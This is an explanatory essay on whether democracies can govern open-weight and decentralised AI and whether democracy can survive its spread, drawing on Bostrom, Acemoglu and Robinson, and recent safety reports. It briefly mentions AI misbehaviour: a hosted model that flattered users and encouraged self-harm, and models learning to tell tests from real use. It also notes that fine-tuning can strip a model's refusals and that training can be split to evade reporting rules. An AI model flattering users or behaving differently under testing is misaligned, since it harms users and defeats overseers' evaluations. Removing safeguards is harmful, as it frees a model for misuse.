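# Can democracies control widely spread AI, and can democracy last if they cannot?

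## What decentralised AI is and what it would mean for a democracy to control it

Decentralised AI is artificial intelligence that many independent parties can hold, run, alter or train without permission from any central party. Much of today's AI fits this description. Companies in China, the United States and Europe publish strong models that anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for which more than a hundred experts reviewed the evidence, found that the best of these models trailed the best unpublished ones by less than a year.

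People draw two conclusions from this and often fail to distinguish them. The control claim is that democratic governments cannot regulate AI effectively once it is widely spread. The sustainability claim is that democracy cannot last if powerful AI is widely spread.

The control claim and the sustainability claim can each be true without the other. If the control claim is right and no government can stop a determined person from running any model, democracy could still do fine, provided that hospitals patch their software, companies that make DNA to order screen their orders, and ordinary courts can deal with the rest. If the control claim is wrong, governments could still end democracy by the way they regulate decentralised AI, for instance if they inspect every computer and read every message. The sustainability claim follows from the control claim only if we add a premise, roughly that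 whatever governments cannot regulate will do enough damage to bring down democratic government, and that premise needs its own evidence.

### Weights, training and running a model

A current AI model is a very large network of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a number that sets how strongly one affects the other, and these numbers are the model's weights. Training finds good values for the weights. Chips process a batch of text, adjust the weights slightly so that the model fits that batch better, share the adjustment with one another and move on to the next batch. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, gives a similar account for lay readers. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, took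 about 235,000 of these updates.

This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer then trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples (fine-tuning), to make it useful and to teach it to refuse certain requests. The finished model is a file of numbers, which anyone who has it can copy like any other file.

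Running a model means loading that file onto chips and giving it an input. This costs far less than training, though the largest models still need hardware and skills that most individuals lack. With a hosted model, the file stays on its owner's servers. The owner can read users' questions and the model's answers, filter them, or turn a customer away. With an open-weight model, the user has the file and can run it without any filter that sits outside the model. Refusals trained into the weights are a little harder to remove, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful training examples can undo them.

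(Many people call such models "open source". Most are not, since their developers keep back the training data and code. Outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from the beginning. For the question of control the weights are what count.)

### Three kinds of decentralisation

AI can spread out in three ways, and they take different powers away from governments.

Publishing a model's weights is the most common form of decentralisation. It lets many people hold and run the model, but training stays in one company's data centres. A government that can reach that company can act until the weights are published. After that, it can no longer monitor what people do with the model or take it away from them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) includes these two losses among five properties that set downloadable models apart, along with broader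 access, easier customisation and the ability to run the model locally.

Even then, governments have some leverage. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that running a published model at scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large clusters that few people can afford. The clusters are a chokepoint, a stage with few suppliers at which a government can enforce a rule. This would constrain somebody who needs a hundred thousand copies working at once, but would do little about somebody who needs only one.

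Training on pooled computers goes further, because it decentralises the making of the model. Many owners contribute computers over the internet, and no central party coordinates them. Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from a company linking several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, which spreads out the machines but keeps control in one place. The obstacle to decentralised training is communication, because chips normally exchange updates constantly over the very fast links inside a data centre. Epoch AI calculates that, at ordinary home upload speeds, the straightforward method would need about 5,000 years to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. Engineers reduce the communication needed by letting each computer work alone for up to 500 steps before it compares results with the others, and by compressing what the computers send.

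Decentralised training works at modest scale. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that contributors trained over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributing machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights in 40 days, and each contributor held only a slice of it. If this method reached the frontier (the most capable models at a given time), a government would have no building to close and no company to impose conditions on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the "no off-switch problem" and warns that regulators' ability to physically detect large training runs could erode within a decade.

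That problem is probably some way off, for two reasons. First, the networks still have some central control. In Agora, a single program called the Authorizer admits every machine to the run, and somebody operates that program. Second, the networks are small. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest frontier models. Their computing was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold at the frontier. At those rates the gap would close in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips to sustain that growth, and did not expect them to catch up this decade. Covenant-72B is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, because by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, near the top of the range that Epoch AI had already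 counted.

A more immediate worry is that ordinary developers could use the same techniques to evade reporting rules. A company could split one training run among several cloud providers so that no piece is large enough to trigger a legal duty to report it. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting requirements, and they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

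AI can also be decentralised among many rival developers in different countries. The limit on a government's control here is legal rather than technical, because its rules end at the border. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Publishing weights compounds the problem, since a single willing developer in a permissive country can make a model available to everyone.

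At present, however, AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Three quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15 percent in China. For several steps in making the chips, a single firm has 80 percent or more of the world market. Very few states therefore have the power to stop a frontier model being built, and decentralisation would not take that power from voters in countries such as Brazil or Belgium, who have never had it.

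### Five powers of control

It is hard to say whether governments can control AI, partly because "control" covers several powers, and a government can gain or lose one without the others. It might be able to stop a model from being built, set conditions on its release, monitor its use, withdraw it, or punish harm afterwards.

| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop it being built | Yes, if the developer, its data centres or its chip supply are within reach | The same, since training is usually just as centralised |
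| Set conditions on release | Yes, and the government can tighten them later | Yes, but only before publication |
| Watch its use | The owner can, and the law can require it to | No central view; some indirect signals |
| Withdraw it | Yes, by order to the owner | No; download sites can remove it, but copies survive |
| Punish harm afterwards | Yes, and the owner's records help to find the culprit | The law still applies, but tracing and dividing the blame are harder |

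A company holds the powers in the hosted column, and a government holds them only through the company. The European Union has put this into law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, in the text as of July 2026, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission may also demand access to a model to test it, and that providers that refuse face fines. The owner of a hosted model can recall it by switching it off. If the model is open-weight, the Commission can make the same request and the company can comply in full, but every copy already downloaded will go on working.

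Two OpenAI releases show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI published later that year, the company could not have recalled the copies already downloaded. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their models, can delist a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person will find another copy.

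Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has more options than the usual choice between "open" and "closed" suggests. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, whose developer first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only when its safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, helped write the framework, so this is a company describing its own conduct. A government could require every developer within its reach to do the same, but it could not correct a mistake once the weights were public. The conditions for release therefore have to be right at the time of publication, based on whatever the tests have shown by then, and testing is getting harder as models learn to tell a test from real use.

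The law can still punish people who misuse decentralised AI. Someone who commits fraud with a downloaded model has still committed fraud. But the police lose a source of evidence, because no company has a record of what the model did or for whom. Responsibility is also harder to assign. One firm may train a model, a second party remove its refusals, a third repackage it and a fourth use it to cause harm, perhaps in four countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear who should then be held accountable. Licence terms do not solve these problems. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

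None of this means that hosted models can be governed safely. The United Nations panel rates their developers' ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient", and notes that regulators mostly see the test results that companies choose to share. A thief could also make a hosted model something like a published one by stealing its weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed case up to December 2025.

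Taken literally, the claim that democracies cannot control decentralised AI is too strong today. Some governments can still stop frontier models from being built, and more can set terms before release. The narrower claim worth debating is that once anyone has published a dangerous model, no democracy can monitor or withdraw it, and the powers democracies still have may not be enough.

### What democracy means, and two ways to lose it

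Whether democracy could survive that depends on what democracy requires. It needs competitive elections that incumbents can lose, rights and the rule of law to bind the winners between elections, and a state able to protect people, enforce the law and otherwise act on what voters decide. Political scientists call that ability state capacity.

Some scholars define democracy by elections alone. Anyone who does will find it harder to believe that democracy's survival depends on controlling AI, since a weak state can still hold a vote. The reason to include state capacity in the definition is that people vote to influence what the government does. If the public elects a government to stop some harm, and the harm continues whoever wins, the election has decided little beyond who holds office.

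A state that is too powerful ends democracy by undermining the first two conditions. A government that can monitor every conversation and automate police work can keep an opposition from ever organising, even while elections continue on schedule. Concentrated AI makes this easier. The United Nations panel warns that concentration in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", and Kryś and colleagues list less concentrated power as one benefit of decentralised training.

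A state too weak to protect its people also ends democracy. They turn for protection to private companies, armed groups, or a leader who promises order as long as nobody questions the methods. Court rulings go unenforced, and people have only the rights they can defend for themselves.

Measures that help a democracy control widely spread AI also tend to increase the danger of autocracy. Checks on who buys chips, identity requirements for users and inspection of private computers would all help a government keep control, but a would-be autocrat would also like to inherit these powers. In its strongest form, the sustainability claim is that any state strong enough to contain widely spread powerful AI is too strong to remain democratic. A critic could answer by showing that some level of state power is enough to contain the AI and still compatible with democracy, and that a real democracy could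 stay at that level. A critic who thinks the harms will be manageable could instead reject the premise that so much containment is necessary.

### What the evidence can establish

No one kind of evidence can settle either claim. Theory can show that if enough people can each cause a catastrophe, one of them eventually will, but not whether that many people will have the ability. History shows how states coped with technologies that spread, and what democracies have rested on, but no earlier technology combined free copying with skilled work across so many fields. Researchers can measure how far published models trail hosted ones and how often people download them, but not what people do with them afterwards. Laboratory tests show what a model can do when someone tries hard to misuse it, while incidents show what somebody actually did, but only where it came to light, and a downloaded model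 leaves fewer traces. When a government's attempt at regulation fails, the cause may be the technology or politics, and a single case rarely shows which. Studies of elections and public debate measure the effects of models that are out of date by the time the results appear, over periods much shorter than the life of a democracy. Untried policy proposals show only that a measure is conceivable. The sustainability claim poses a particular difficulty because it concerns what *cannot* last. One democracy that flourished for a few generations among widely spread powerful AI would refute it, but no country has had more than a few years of such AI. Governments will have to decide before then. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the United Nations panel call this an evidence dilemma, because by the time the proof arrives, it may be too late to act on it.

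## The argument that states fail when many people can cause great harm

Much of the theory behind the sustainability claim is older than today's AI. It rests on a view of what states are for, and the reasoning runs in four steps:

1. People accept a state's authority because it protects them from one another.
2. Technology gives small groups, and eventually individuals, the means to do harm that once took an army.
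3. Ordinary policing cannot stop all of these people, and the threat of punishment does not deter some of them.
4. The state then either fails to protect its citizens and loses its claim to their obedience, or watches everyone so that it can protect them.

Democracy ends whether the state becomes too weak or too strong. Published AI models could bring this about sooner by giving many more people expert help.

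### Protection in exchange for obedience

Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that people obey the state in exchange for protection. Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, explains the idea in Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019). People give up some of their freedom, and in return the state acts as a referee that settles disputes, punishes theft and murder, and enforces contracts. Without a referee, everyone lives in fear of their neighbours. If the state cannot protect people, they lose this reason to obey it.

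Wittes and Blum, in *The Future of Violence* (2015), ask what becomes of this bargain when "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". Wittes edits the legal site Lawfare and Blum teaches law at Harvard. They describe many-to-many threats, in which networked computers, biotechnology and robotics let individuals attack strangers on another continent. In one real case they discuss, a man in California tricked women and teenage girls into installing software that recorded them, and then blackmailed them. The FBI caught him and he went to prison for six years. Wittes and Blum then imagine the same man in Nigeria, and point out that many countries lack the will or the means to pursue him.

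They wonder whether all this leaves the state "toothless" but do not conclude that it does. According to American University's *Book Review*, they still expect the state to be people's main protector and want to give it more power to monitor networks. They would also set liability standards for software and require manufacturers to build in safety features, much as cars must have airbags. In their view, security does not always reduce liberty. Rome had to patrol its roads before travellers could use them safely, and airport screening, though intrusive, leaves people freer to fly.

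Downloaded models, unlike roads and airports, have no state-controlled point that every user passes through. The nearest equivalent comes later, when a user tries to buy DNA or break into a network.

This trend could lead to what the political scientist Daniel Deudney calls omniviolence. In the Nautilus article, Torres explains omniviolence by the ratio of killers to killed, which falls as weapons improve. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three people fill three trucks with ten million one-inch drones, each carrying a gram or two of explosive and software that recognises targets. If a tenth of the drones succeed, the three people will have killed a million. Torres finds it hard to see how the system of states could survive weapons like that.

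The ratio includes only the people who launch the attack. Somebody also has to make ten million drones and ten million explosive charges, and a government can watch for an order that large. It has much less to look for when the weapon is software, which anyone can copy, or a virus, which copies itself. Torres also acknowledges that defensive technology may stay ahead of offensive technology, or that new tools may empower people less than expected.

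A state can also fail to protect people without losing their obedience. No state has ever prevented every murder, and people keep obeying states that fail them fairly often. By Hobbes's reasoning, they have grounds to stop obeying only if someone else would protect them better. But if anyone can attack anyone, private guards and local militias will not be much use either. Frightened citizens might well stay with the state and let it do whatever it says is necessary. So of the two outcomes in the fourth step, mass surveillance looks more likely than collapse, at least in countries whose states already work well.

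The argument so far applies to dictatorships too, since they also have to protect people. But unlike a democracy, a dictatorship can start watching everyone without becoming a different kind of state.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more exact in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

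The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for more than a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

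The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states or protect what they share, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
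- Diverse motivations. People and states want a wide range of things, many of them act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Every democracy, including Denmark, is semi-anarchic by this definition, because none has ever been able to make serious crime virtually impossible. To leave this condition through policing, a country would need powers that no free society has had.

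Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A government might have shut down every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. It might have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some.

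Before long, extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have begun to destroy cities. In the optimistic version, the authorities would have responded with paid informants, frequent raids on homes and execution on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order would have collapsed and factions would have fought civil wars with nuclear weapons. Democracy would not have survived either version, because the state would have either watched everyone or ceased to exist.

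The more a weapon destroys, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities might well escape destruction if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If a year's work by the same team could instead produce a disease that kills billions, he would expect civilisation to end within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

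Some of the dangers he describes don't require malice. A technology could give states a strong reason to strike first, and he names AI as one that might. Another could lead many people to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as carbon emissions do. He also imagines an invention that lets criminal enterprises grow far larger, and thinks that only unprecedented surveillance might contain it. This last case is closest to the everyday worry about AI, which is about widespread fraud rather than one terrible attack.

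Bostrom considers four ways to reduce the danger and thinks two of them offer only limited protection. Stopping technology altogether would be ruinous, though he favours slowing dangerous research relative to protective research. Changing people's motives would work only if it reached almost everybody. His first remedy is preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group, even one that no punishment would deter, from carrying out a gravely illegal act. His second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful incentives to defect.

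Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country with inadequate policing would endanger all the others. That would include a democracy that restrained its police to protect its citizens' liberties. Bostrom compares a country that limits policing because its constitution guarantees privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

The sustainability claim might be true even if the world is not vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, because a democracy could fall after attacks that killed far fewer than 15 percent of humanity.

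### A worked example

A short formula shows which assumptions matter most:

Expected successes a year = N × p × (1 − q)

N is the number of people able to carry out a very destructive attack, p is the chance that each of them tries in a given year, and q is the share of attempts that somebody stops. The figures below are invented.

Suppose that 10,000 people have the ability to cause great harm, that one in a million of them tries each year, and that the authorities stop half of the attempts. On average, 0.005 attempts would succeed each year, or one every 200 years. If a published model gave the same ability to 10 million people and nothing else changed, five would succeed each year. To get back to one every 200 years, the authorities would have to stop 99.95 percent of attempts.

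| Case | N | p | q | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people able | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 50% | 0.005 |
| Many people able | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 50% | 5 |
| Many able, near-perfect policing | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 99.95% | 0.005 |
| Many able, attempts much rarer | 10 million | 1 in 50 million | 50% | 0.1 |
| Many able, surveillance provokes more attempts | 10 million | 5 in 1 million | 90% | 5 |

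Even the first row's rate of 0.005 successes a year means about a 39 percent chance of at least one success in a century, if attempts are independent of one another. But they may not be independent. Bostrom notes that one attack would put the idea in everyone's mind, which would raise p for the next.

Stopping 99.95 percent of attempts requires finding the people planning them, and any method of doing so will also flag innocent people. A screen that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people would flag 10,000 of the 10 million. About ten people in that population are planning an attack in any year, so there would be a thousand false alarms for each real plotter. Bostrom supposes that, after several great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter, but this screen would flag ten times that many.

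The harm from 10,000 false alarms depends on how the state responds to them. A large country's police could interview 10,000 people a year without much trouble, but detaining that many without evidence would be a scandal in any democracy. Either way, to run the screen, the state has to monitor all 10 million people before most of them have done anything suspicious.

Nobody knows the real values of N, p or q. An attacker needs materials, money and somewhere to work as well as skill, so a model that supplies expertise raises N only among people who can get the rest. Past attacks are a weak guide to p, because most of the people who wanted to cause a catastrophe had no means of doing it. It is hard to estimate q because plots that fizzle out or that the police stop early often leave no public record.

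The most commonly borrowed estimate of p is also easy to misread, because it is a proportion of people and p is a yearly rate. Bostrom finds it plausible that the undeterrable residual includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them acted only once in fifty years, p would be one in 50 million. Ten million able people would then produce one success every ten years, and the authorities would need to stop 97.5 percent of attempts to restore the original risk. That would still be difficult, but it allows fifty times as many failures as 99.95 percent does.

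Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, so half measures look almost useless. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet. It could be one or many thousands. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number needed is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of, say, three to six powers of ten, halving the attackers would prevent devastation in only 5 to 10 percent of cases.

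The same reasoning counts against moderate surveillance, though he does not draw that conclusion. Raising q from 50 to 75 percent also halves the number of successful attacks, so it should also reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Anyone who accepts this calculation must favor either extreme surveillance or something else that works on the same scale. But the calculation applies only to harm that is all or nothing. If each attack kills thousands rather than everyone, halving the attacks halves the deaths, which would matter a great deal to a democracy trying to keep its citizens' trust.

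Better defences can stop enough attacks because their effects multiply. Suppose an attack must get past three independent defences, each of which stops 92 percent of attempts. Together they stop about 99.95 percent, the rate that looked so hard to reach by policing alone, and let through about one attempt in 2,000. For a biological attack, the three might be a DNA supplier that screens its orders, a laboratory that checks who uses its equipment, and a health service that contains the outbreak early. None of them involves reading anyone's messages. This calculation assumes the defences are independent, but a capable model that helps an attacker past one may well help with the other two. Many more than one attempt in 2,000 would then succeed.

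Defences can also make a successful attack less harmful, as a vaccine does. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes once people can afford to keep the damage within acceptable limits. So it matters a good deal whether the defences are in place before N reaches 10 million.

### Whether the hypothesis assumes its conclusion

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

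The vulnerable world hypothesis may be impossible to settle. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. Even if someone did invent a cheap means of destroying civilisation, this would not show that the invention had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen proposes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if it remains semi-anarchic. He sees a continuum of positions between the two. He thinks many technology enthusiasts take the friendly world for granted, as he did for most of his life.

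A good record so far is not much of an argument for the friendly world. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide. Once their chemists understood this, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the planet alight, and nothing in its history would have given a warning. (He has made only basic checks of the chemistry.)

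Nielsen also gives a reason to think the urn is a misleading picture. How dangerous an invention is depends on what surrounds it, so the balls can change colour after someone has drawn them. Fire does less damage where there are fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in old software is a serious danger to a hospital that has not updated its computers, but updating them makes the danger minor.

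Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, makes the sharper complaint that the hypothesis seems to "beg the question". Its premise is that technology continues to develop, which Bostrom mostly pictures as random draws from an urn. But invention that nobody steers is itself semi-anarchic, so on this view the premise already includes the anarchy. Ćirković wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that governments can identify the dangerous branches early and avoid them. He answers the objection that this is too complicated with the example of a car mechanic, who can repair a machine with thousands of parts because he has a working picture of what each group of parts does.

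That is a little unfair to Bostrom, who does discuss steering research. He allows for it by suggesting that we imagine the balls in the urn have textures that hint at their colour.

The charge is harder to answer when it is directed at Bostrom's wording. He defines an "easy nukes" vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, devastation is extremely likely. It follows from this definition that ordinary policing will fail to contain any such technology. The word "sufficiently" in the hypothesis also makes it hard to test, because whenever a civilisation survives, a believer can reply that it must have moved far enough out of the semi-anarchic condition. These problems don't make the hypothesis false, and they are not much of a criticism of Bostrom, who offers the hypothesis as a way of thinking about policy. But they are a good criticism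 of anyone who cites it as evidence that published AI models will bring down governments. That person still has to show that some particular model, in the world as it is, meets the definition.

For open-weight models, Ćirković's mapping would amount to finding out what a model can do before anyone publishes it.

People who favour fast and open technological progress object on other grounds. They expect most dangerous inventions to have an antidote, and argue that the more people are inventing, the better the chance that the antidote arrives first. If the danger arrives first, faster progress should shorten the wait for the antidote. A regulator who tries to hold back dangerous inventions will often hold back antidotes by mistake, especially in AI, where the same system can find security flaws for attackers to exploit or for engineers to fix.

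This reply is incomplete because an antidote must be put in place as well as invented. Anyone can download a new model within hours of its release, but a hospital may take months to replace its software, and building a vaccine factory takes even longer. Faster research does little to speed up either, so it can give more people the ability to attack well before the protection is in place. The reply also depends on every serious danger having an antidote, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may not have one.

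### Watching everyone

Bostrom sketches one form that sufficient policing might take, the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software examines the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 a person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of uses such a system might have.

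He says the hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and that he has not tried to weigh them. Surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down people who live differently. If a world government fell into the wrong hands, political progress might stop for good. Even a system that officials built but left switched off would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

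Bostrom's case for taking the risk is largely about timing. A reliable system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. A careful project begun in calm times could also prevent a frightened government from starting a much worse one in a crisis. His argument supports only a power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns. Ćirković, though critical of Bostrom, defends him here and stresses that the measures become more severe only in proportion to the threat.

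The last of these replies is the weakest. A law can limit surveillance to plots that 99 percent of people abhor, but the cameras that detect a bomb-maker will also detect somebody organising a strike. The power stays narrow only while the people who hold it obey the law. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022) weighs the costs and benefits, relaxing the favourable assumptions one at a time, and concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. A global system would also give rulers the power to prevent catastrophes without giving them a reason to use it for that purpose, and governments have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history.

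Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. In the formula, raising q would then also raise p. If surveillance increased the share of attempts stopped from 50 to 90 percent but made five times as many people try, there would still be five successes a year, and the country would have given up its privacy without becoming any safer. A novel is weak evidence for an effect that large, and Ćirković offers no measurements. But nobody has measured whether the effect is small either, as Bostrom's case for surveillance assumes.

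Nielsen is not persuaded that the benefits of such a regime would justify it, and suspects there are other solutions. But he does not rule out surveillance altogether. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German, yet has done him little harm. This suggests to him that the damage depends on who holds the information and what constrains them, and he asks whether engineers and lawmakers could design monitoring that protects liberty. Bostrom has a similar hope for systems that work only when several independent parties agree, but does not say how likely anyone is to achieve this.

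For now, Bostrom suggests starting with much more modest measures: tracking key biological materials and equipment, making suppliers check who their customers are, and vetting the staff of certain laboratories. He warns that these measures cover only some of the dangers and may not work for long. They would require little sacrifice from a democracy, and they can work as long as an attacker still needs to buy something from a supplier. They would not stop an attack that needs only software and an ordinary computer.

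## Arguments that dispersed AI protects democracy or weakens the state too far

Bostrom's remedies would make governments much more powerful. Many people who care about democracy think the greater danger is that one government or a few companies will control the best AI, so they want it spread widely. Others expect that spread to leave the state too weak to govern. An older theory of how countries stay free is consistent with both fears.

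### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Society here means citizens and the bodies they organise, such as unions, churches, newspapers and parties. The book calls the state the Leviathan, after Hobbes. The Leviathan is despotic where it is too strong for society to restrain, and absent where it is too weak to enforce its laws. Free countries are in the corridor between these two conditions.

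The economist Samuel Hammond compares Switzerland with Afghanistan in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). Both countries have mountains and strong local loyalties. Afghanistan's state never overcame them, which left an opening for the Taliban to offer order. Switzerland's 26 cantons run many of their own affairs but share a working legal order, so a very decentralised country can still have a strong state. Perhaps a country with decentralised AI can too, as long as its courts and police keep working.

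*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives several reasons why the corridor is narrow. State and society both keep trying to gain power. The right balance differs between countries, so one country can't simply copy another's institutions. New technology can also strengthen one side before the other has adapted. Whether a country stays in the corridor therefore depends on which side gains more from AI, and how soon. If AI strengthened both equally, the country could stay in the corridor with a far more capable state and far more capable citizens.

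In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that writers who think the path is narrow underrate the institutions that have steered market democracies past earlier predictions of crisis. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can measure how close a country is to the edge of the corridor. The theory also has no obvious place for a large AI company. Such a company counts as part of society because it is not the state, but citizens can't vote it out. If it gained power at the government's expense, society would look stronger under the theory, even though most people would have less say than before.

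### How AI could push a country either way

Bullock and colleagues write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that does at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They start from what the anthropologist James C. Scott called legibility, which is how much of a society its government can see and measure. A register of births, for example, makes a population more legible.

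AI could let governments see and interpret nearly everything people do. Police mostly look at camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but AI could analyse it continuously. As monitoring gets cheaper, governments will probably watch more things and enforce more laws to the letter. Bullock and colleagues call the extreme case "perfect enforcement". Their example is Tesla's self-driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Tesla recalled the software over this in 2022, although people do it all the time and the police usually let it go.

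Suppose the fine for a rolling stop is $200 and the police catch one in a hundred. A driver who does it once a day pays about $730 a year. Under perfect enforcement, the same driver would owe $73,000 without any change in the law. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, since legislators would have to repeal laws that were tolerable only because nobody enforced them. A healthy democracy might do that, but a would-be autocrat might prefer to leave everyone in breach of some law and choose whom to prosecute.

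AI could also make society harder for governments to monitor. It could design convoluted financial arrangements, invent identities and act for its users more often than officials can track. Digital payments helped suppress black markets in countries like India, but cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new options. If citizens and private groups get powerful AI sooner than governments do, the state may lose both its ability to govern and its legitimacy. Some groups could use widely available AI to manipulate elections or organise insurgencies.

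Bullock and colleagues then describe three ways AI enters government, one of which is through the decisions of individual officials. In the United States, tax software automatically audits people who claim a credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of these audits. A more capable system could consider people's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI for a bad decision, and if many agencies used the same model, a fault in it would affect them all.

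AI could also concentrate power within government agencies. Software could make decisions centrally, with few officials meeting the public. If an agency's leaders controlled the AI and no rule forced them to take input from elsewhere, a handful of people would decide everything. Each official replaced by software would be one fewer person who could refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it.

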